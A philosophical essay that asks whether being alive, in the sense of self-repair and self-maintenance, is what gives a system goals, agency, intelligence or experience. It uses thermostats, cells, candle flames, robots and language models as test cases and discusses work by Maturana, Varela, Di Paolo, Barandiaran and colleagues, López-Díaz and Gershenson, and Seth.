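Some living things, like thermostats, can stop working without ceasing to exist. A bacterial spore can go for years without detectable metabolism and then revive, and frozen human embryos have grown into healthy babies after more than 25 years in storage. A living cell at room temperature falls apart quickly without constant repair, but a thermostat in a drawer also corrodes eventually. Their rates of decay differ in degree, and the bigger difference is that the cell repairs itself.

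### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this self-repair a name, autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". In a single cell it works like this:

1. Small molecules enter the cell through its membrane.
2. Enzymes inside the cell turn some of them into new parts, including fatty molecules and more enzymes.
3. The fatty molecules join the membrane and replace those it has lost.
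4. The membrane holds the enzymes and their half-finished products close together. Without it they would drift apart, and the reactions that make new membrane would stop.

Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe simulated a very simple version in 1974. A catalyst on a grid turned particles of raw material into links, which joined into a closed chain around it. Raw material could cross the chain, but the catalyst and loose links couldn't. Links in the chain broke down at random, and loose links trapped inside could drift into the gap and close it. Nothing in the simulation measured the gap or compared it with a target, so a system can maintain itself without anything like a setpoint.

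A thermostat is almost the opposite case, because it has a setpoint but makes none of its own parts.

Maturana and Varela at first denied that living systems have purposes. Varela later argued, with Andreas Weber, that a system that makes itself has a purpose of its own. According to Barrett, the meaning of "value" became ambiguous with this change. The original theory only ruled out actions that would destroy a cell, which does not show that some things are good for the cell.

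### Doing better or worse before dying

Imagine two cells that fall apart when their energy runs out, one with 9 units left and the other with 1. Both are still making themselves, so autopoiesis alone gives no reason to say that the second is worse off. Di Paolo's (2005) *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* added another capacity, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is heading towards the limits of its survival and change course before it reaches them.

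A cell's survival depends on whether its energy is rising or falling, as well as on how much it has. A cell that has 4 units of energy and loses 1 an hour will be dead in four hours, so an adaptive cell would swim away. If it had only 2 units but was gaining energy, it would be safe for now and would stay where it was. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later ideas like this one as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

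Di Paolo divided an adaptive action into four phases. The system senses a bad trend, starts a response, reverses the trend and ends the response. A thermostat goes through the same phases whenever it responds to a cold room, so these phases don't distinguish a cell from a thermostat. If anything does, it is that the cell acts to avoid its own death, while the thermostat only keeps the room near a set temperature.

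### Three conditions for agency

Many definitions of an agent are loose enough to include a thermostat. One well-known textbook counts anything that people can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), proposed three stricter conditions. (Abel and colleagues, who argue that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, count four because they split the last one in two.)

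The first is individuality, which means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must draw their own boundaries, as a cell does by making a membrane.

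The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't just undergo it. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still steers. Nor can the path of the movement, because someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. The diver's muscles brought about the change from standing to falling. In symbols, the system's state S and the environment's state E affect each other:

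dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

An agent can also change a condition, p, that governs how it and its surroundings affect each other. The size of the change, Δp, depends on the agent's state, S. A thermostat seems to pass this test, since in the invented room described earlier it changes the heating term from 0 to 6 degrees an hour. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that whoever builds the model often decides whether something counts as a condition like p or as just another variable.

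The third condition is normativity, which means that the activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they aren't aimed at anything the person wants.

A kitten that its mother is keeping warm meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the mother does the warming. Someone asleep in a centrally heated house is in the kitten's position. The table applies the conditions to four other cases:

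| Case | Marks itself off | Source of activity | Standard of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, people decide whether the boiler is part of it | Yes, it switches the heater | No, someone sets the dial |
| Candle flame | Partly, its heat supplies it with wax vapour | No, it burns whatever vapour reaches it | Doubtful, it can go out but does nothing to prevent that |
| Bacterium swimming to food | Yes, it makes its own membrane | Yes, it changes how often it tumbles | Yes, the food keeps it alive |
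| Person fetching firewood | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the aim may have little to do with survival |

The flame is the hardest to classify. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, the burning vapour makes more heat, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Each process keeps another going, and none would last long alone, which is very close to Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an individual. The flame falls short mainly because it has no other way to burn when the wax runs low. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) give another reason in *A Matter of Time*, which is that a flame doesn't make or repair the things that sustain it. For example, a candle flame can't make a wick.

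### Rebuilding in time

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that the word "agency" covers four properties that researchers should keep apart:

- **Autonomy:** the system keeps rebuilding the parts that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** its responses tend to keep it alive.
- **Agency:** it uses its internal organisation to act in advance, before a danger or opportunity has fully arrived.
- **Open-endedness:** it can develop new ways of sensing and acting, beyond choosing among those it already has.

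This requires more than the 2009 definition does. A cell that only corrected its course after something had gone wrong would be goal-directed but not yet an agent. A thermostat is not even goal-directed, because people chose what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success.

López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a diagram of everything a cell does to build itself and respond to its surroundings, then delete one relation at a time to find out which properties depend on which. Without sensing and response, the system can still rebuild itself but can't adjust to its environment. With more deletions, what remains may keep traces of its past but no longer be able to rebuild itself. Because one system can have memory without self-repair while another has self-repair with hardly any memory, the results can't be ranked on a single scale.

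Their main addition is time. An enzyme speeds up a reaction within a fraction of a second, but it wears out over hours or days, and other processes have to replace it before too many copies fail. A diagram of which part makes which leaves out these time limits, so López-Díaz and Gershenson give each process a characteristic time, τ. They then require at least one of certain differences between these times to be positive and at least one to be negative, which is supposed to stop the loop from collapsing into a simple chain.

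This formula doesn't test whether something has to meet repair deadlines, though the idea that living things have to meet them is a good one. The list of differences includes both τ₁ − τ₂ and τ₂ − τ₁ for the same pair of processes, so one is positive and the other negative whenever the two times are unequal, which is also true of the hour and minute hands of a clock.

Their proposed measurements are more useful. One, the Semantic Closure Index, looks at the parts that a system needs to turn what it senses into what it does:

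SCI = Σ W(i) × own(i) / Σ W(i)

W(i) is how much working part i matters to the system's survival, and own(i) is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains that part and 0 otherwise. López-Díaz and Gershenson write own(i) as two separate yes-or-no terms. A thermostat scores 0 because it maintains neither its strip nor its switch. A cell that makes all its own receptors and enzymes scores 1. A robot that can replace every working part except its processor scores 0.5 if the processor matters as much as all the other parts together. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures preliminary, and someone still has to decide what counts as a part.

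### Would a self-repairing robot qualify?

On the index, self-maintenance is a matter of degree, and there are many intermediate cases. A human red blood cell has no nucleus and can't make new proteins, so it wears out after about four months. A virus can't rebuild itself without a host. López-Díaz and Gershenson also describe synthetic polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce without biological ingredients, but they don't count these bubbles as cells or agents.

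A smooth scale can still contain a threshold. Suppose a robot has ten equally important kinds of part that each wear out within five years. If it can make nine of them, it scores 0.9 but still breaks down within five years. Learning to make the tenth adds only 0.1 to its score, but wear no longer limits how long it can last.

However, organisms don't make everything they need. People can't make vitamin C, and without it their gums bleed and old wounds reopen. Vitamin C seems to be food rather than a part that the body fails to make, but a robot's designer could say the same of the robot's computer chips. *Defining Agency* seems to allow this, because it counts a process as part of the environment if the system depends on the process but not vice versa. A chip factory doesn't depend on the robot that uses its chips, just as an orange grove doesn't depend on a person who eats its oranges.

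A robot vacuum cleaner nearly meets the same definition. Driving takes it to its charging dock, charging fills the battery, and the battery powers the driving. None of these could continue for long without the others, and the robot changes course when its battery is low. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude it because they also require the system as a whole to do the regulating, rather than a component that follows a fixed rule.

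But that requirement is hard to apply to bacteria. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, so a fixed sensing circuit seems to control much of its swimming, whatever the rest of the cell needs. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid the problem by using the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they say the status of reflexes is still an open question. A strict requirement excludes some of the best-studied behaviour in biology along with the vacuum cleaner, but one loose enough to include that behaviour may also make the vacuum cleaner an agent.

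A robot that could make all its own parts, find its own energy and change how it did both would probably qualify as having goals of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary. López-Díaz and Gershenson would accept a non-living agent with the right organisation. They say a language model lacks this organisation by itself, because it doesn't maintain its hardware or power supply, but they think it could be part of a larger system that does.

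Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, limits cognition to living things, where it varies by degree from bacteria to people. Materials that sense and remember have only "proto-cognition" on this view, because they don't maintain themselves and have no standards of their own. Dodig-Crnkovic defines intelligence as the ability of an *organism* to learn, solve problems and adapt. If we replace "organism" with "system", many machines meet the definition, so excluding them needs an argument that the definition doesn't supply.

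### Goals that have nothing to do with survival

It is hard to derive an organism's goals from its need to survive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die after they spawn. Natural selection favours traits that help an organism or its relatives leave descendants, even when those traits kill the organism. If the bee's real goal is the survival of its colony, then the bee, like a thermostat, serves something beyond itself.

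People are an even harder case. A hunger striker may risk death for a political cause, yet the goal is still the striker's own. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for this because their definition covers habits and social practices as well as metabolism, since these can also keep themselves going. Someone who runs every morning finds it easier to run the next day, and may feel uneasy after missing a week. The habit can weaken and die out, so it has a kind of survival of its own, which actions can serve or undermine.

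This allows for human goals, but it also weakens the link between goals and life. If a self-sustaining habit can supply goals, a machine might have goals of its own without producing any of its own molecules. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers look for such habits in robots.

Self-maintenance is also a poor guide to how far a goal belongs to someone. A person with a pacemaker maintains themselves a little less completely, because they depend on a factory for part of what keeps their heart beating, but their friendships and ambitions are as much their own as before. Many of those ambitions came from parents, teachers or employers. They still seem to be the person's own because the person can reconsider them and would keep at least some of them. Being alive doesn't guarantee this, since Frankfurt's wanton is fully alive but doesn't care which desire it acts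 on.

So the objection is right that the setpoint isn't the thermostat's own goal. The thermostat can't reconsider the setpoint, and nothing about the device depends on it. But being alive explains only part of what it means to have a goal of one's own, and it explains more about a bacterium's search for food than about a person's choice of career.

### Life and experience

Anil Seth's suspicion that consciousness depends on being alive concerns experience more than intelligence. In 2025 he gave roughly these reasons for it:

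1. People can separate a computer's program from its hardware. In a brain there is no clean division of this sort, because the cells that send signals also have to keep themselves alive, and their chemistry affects the signals.
2. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the condition of the body, including its temperature and heart rate. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are what this regulation is like from the inside.
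3. The regulation goes all the way down to single cells that keep rebuilding themselves.

If experience arises from this activity, a program that only simulated the activity would not have feelings, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

This suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) reviewed the research on biological self-maintenance and found that it explains how organisms keep themselves alive, but generally doesn't explain why this should feel like something. The body also regulates blood pressure without the person noticing. So even if life is necessary for experience, it isn't enough to explain why people feel some kinds of regulation and not others.

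Seth presents the idea as plausible but not established, and thinks machines would become better candidates for consciousness as they became more like living things.

### Does the source of a goal affect how well a system pursues it?

A thermostat in a mountain hut might run on a battery that fails permanently if the room drops below 10 degrees. It would then have a stake in keeping the room warm, because otherwise it would never work again. But this stake wouldn't make it more capable, since it would follow the same rule as before. A candle under the sensor would still give it a false reading of the room's temperature, and it still couldn't do anything about a broken boiler.

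A functionalist would expect this. On that view, how well a system pursues a goal depends on what it can detect, remember, work out and do, not on where the goal came from. A plumber who mends a stranger's boiler for money may find the fault much faster than the owner, even if only the owner needs the heating. Similarly, Dennett's robot is built to protect someone who is hibernating. Someone else gave it this mission, but it would still need great intelligence to carry it out.

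A thermostat that grew its own metal strips would still respond wrongly to the candle. This weakens one reply open to defenders of the life view, that the hut's thermostat was an unfair test because it doesn't make itself.

Those who tie intelligence to living organisation have a better reply on how a system decides what matters. A thermostat registers temperature only because an engineer chose that variable. A person in a hut can be harmed by smoke, hunger, thirst or frostbite, and so has reason to notice them all and weigh them against each other. Something that has to keep itself alive in a changing world can't rely on anyone to list the relevant variables in advance.

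This probably helps explain why broad intelligence evolved in living things. It doesn't show that only living things can have it, because engineers can give a machine many goals or train it on a wide range of problems. The language models that solve Olympiad problems do nothing to keep themselves running. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that AI systems can acquire impressive skills without maintaining themselves, and deny only that success means anything to the systems.

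They also propose a measure of intelligence that includes survival. It is the skill a system gains, multiplied by how well the system has kept itself alive and divided by the resources it used to learn. A system that learns fast by destroying itself gets a low score. This could work well for comparing how organisms cope with new surroundings, but it gives odd results for people. A doctor who worked out how a new disease spreads and died of it in the process would score worse than a colleague who learned half as much and stayed healthy. Most people would call the first doctor unlucky, not less intelligent.

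Functionalists can also accept more of the life view than its defenders sometimes suppose. Self-maintenance is a pattern of causes and effects in which parts make and repair one another. If having goals of one's own requires that pattern, a functionalist can require it of machines too, and would then disagree little with Barandiaran and colleagues. But the machine would have to repair an actual body, not just simulate the repairs.

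If a family moves out and cuts off the gas, the thermostat will keep closing its circuit in the empty house. A cat they leave behind will soon look for food and warmth elsewhere. Its needs explain why it leaves, but it finds another house because it can also remember, search and climb. A creature with the same needs but only a thermostat's abilities would stay in the house and freeze.
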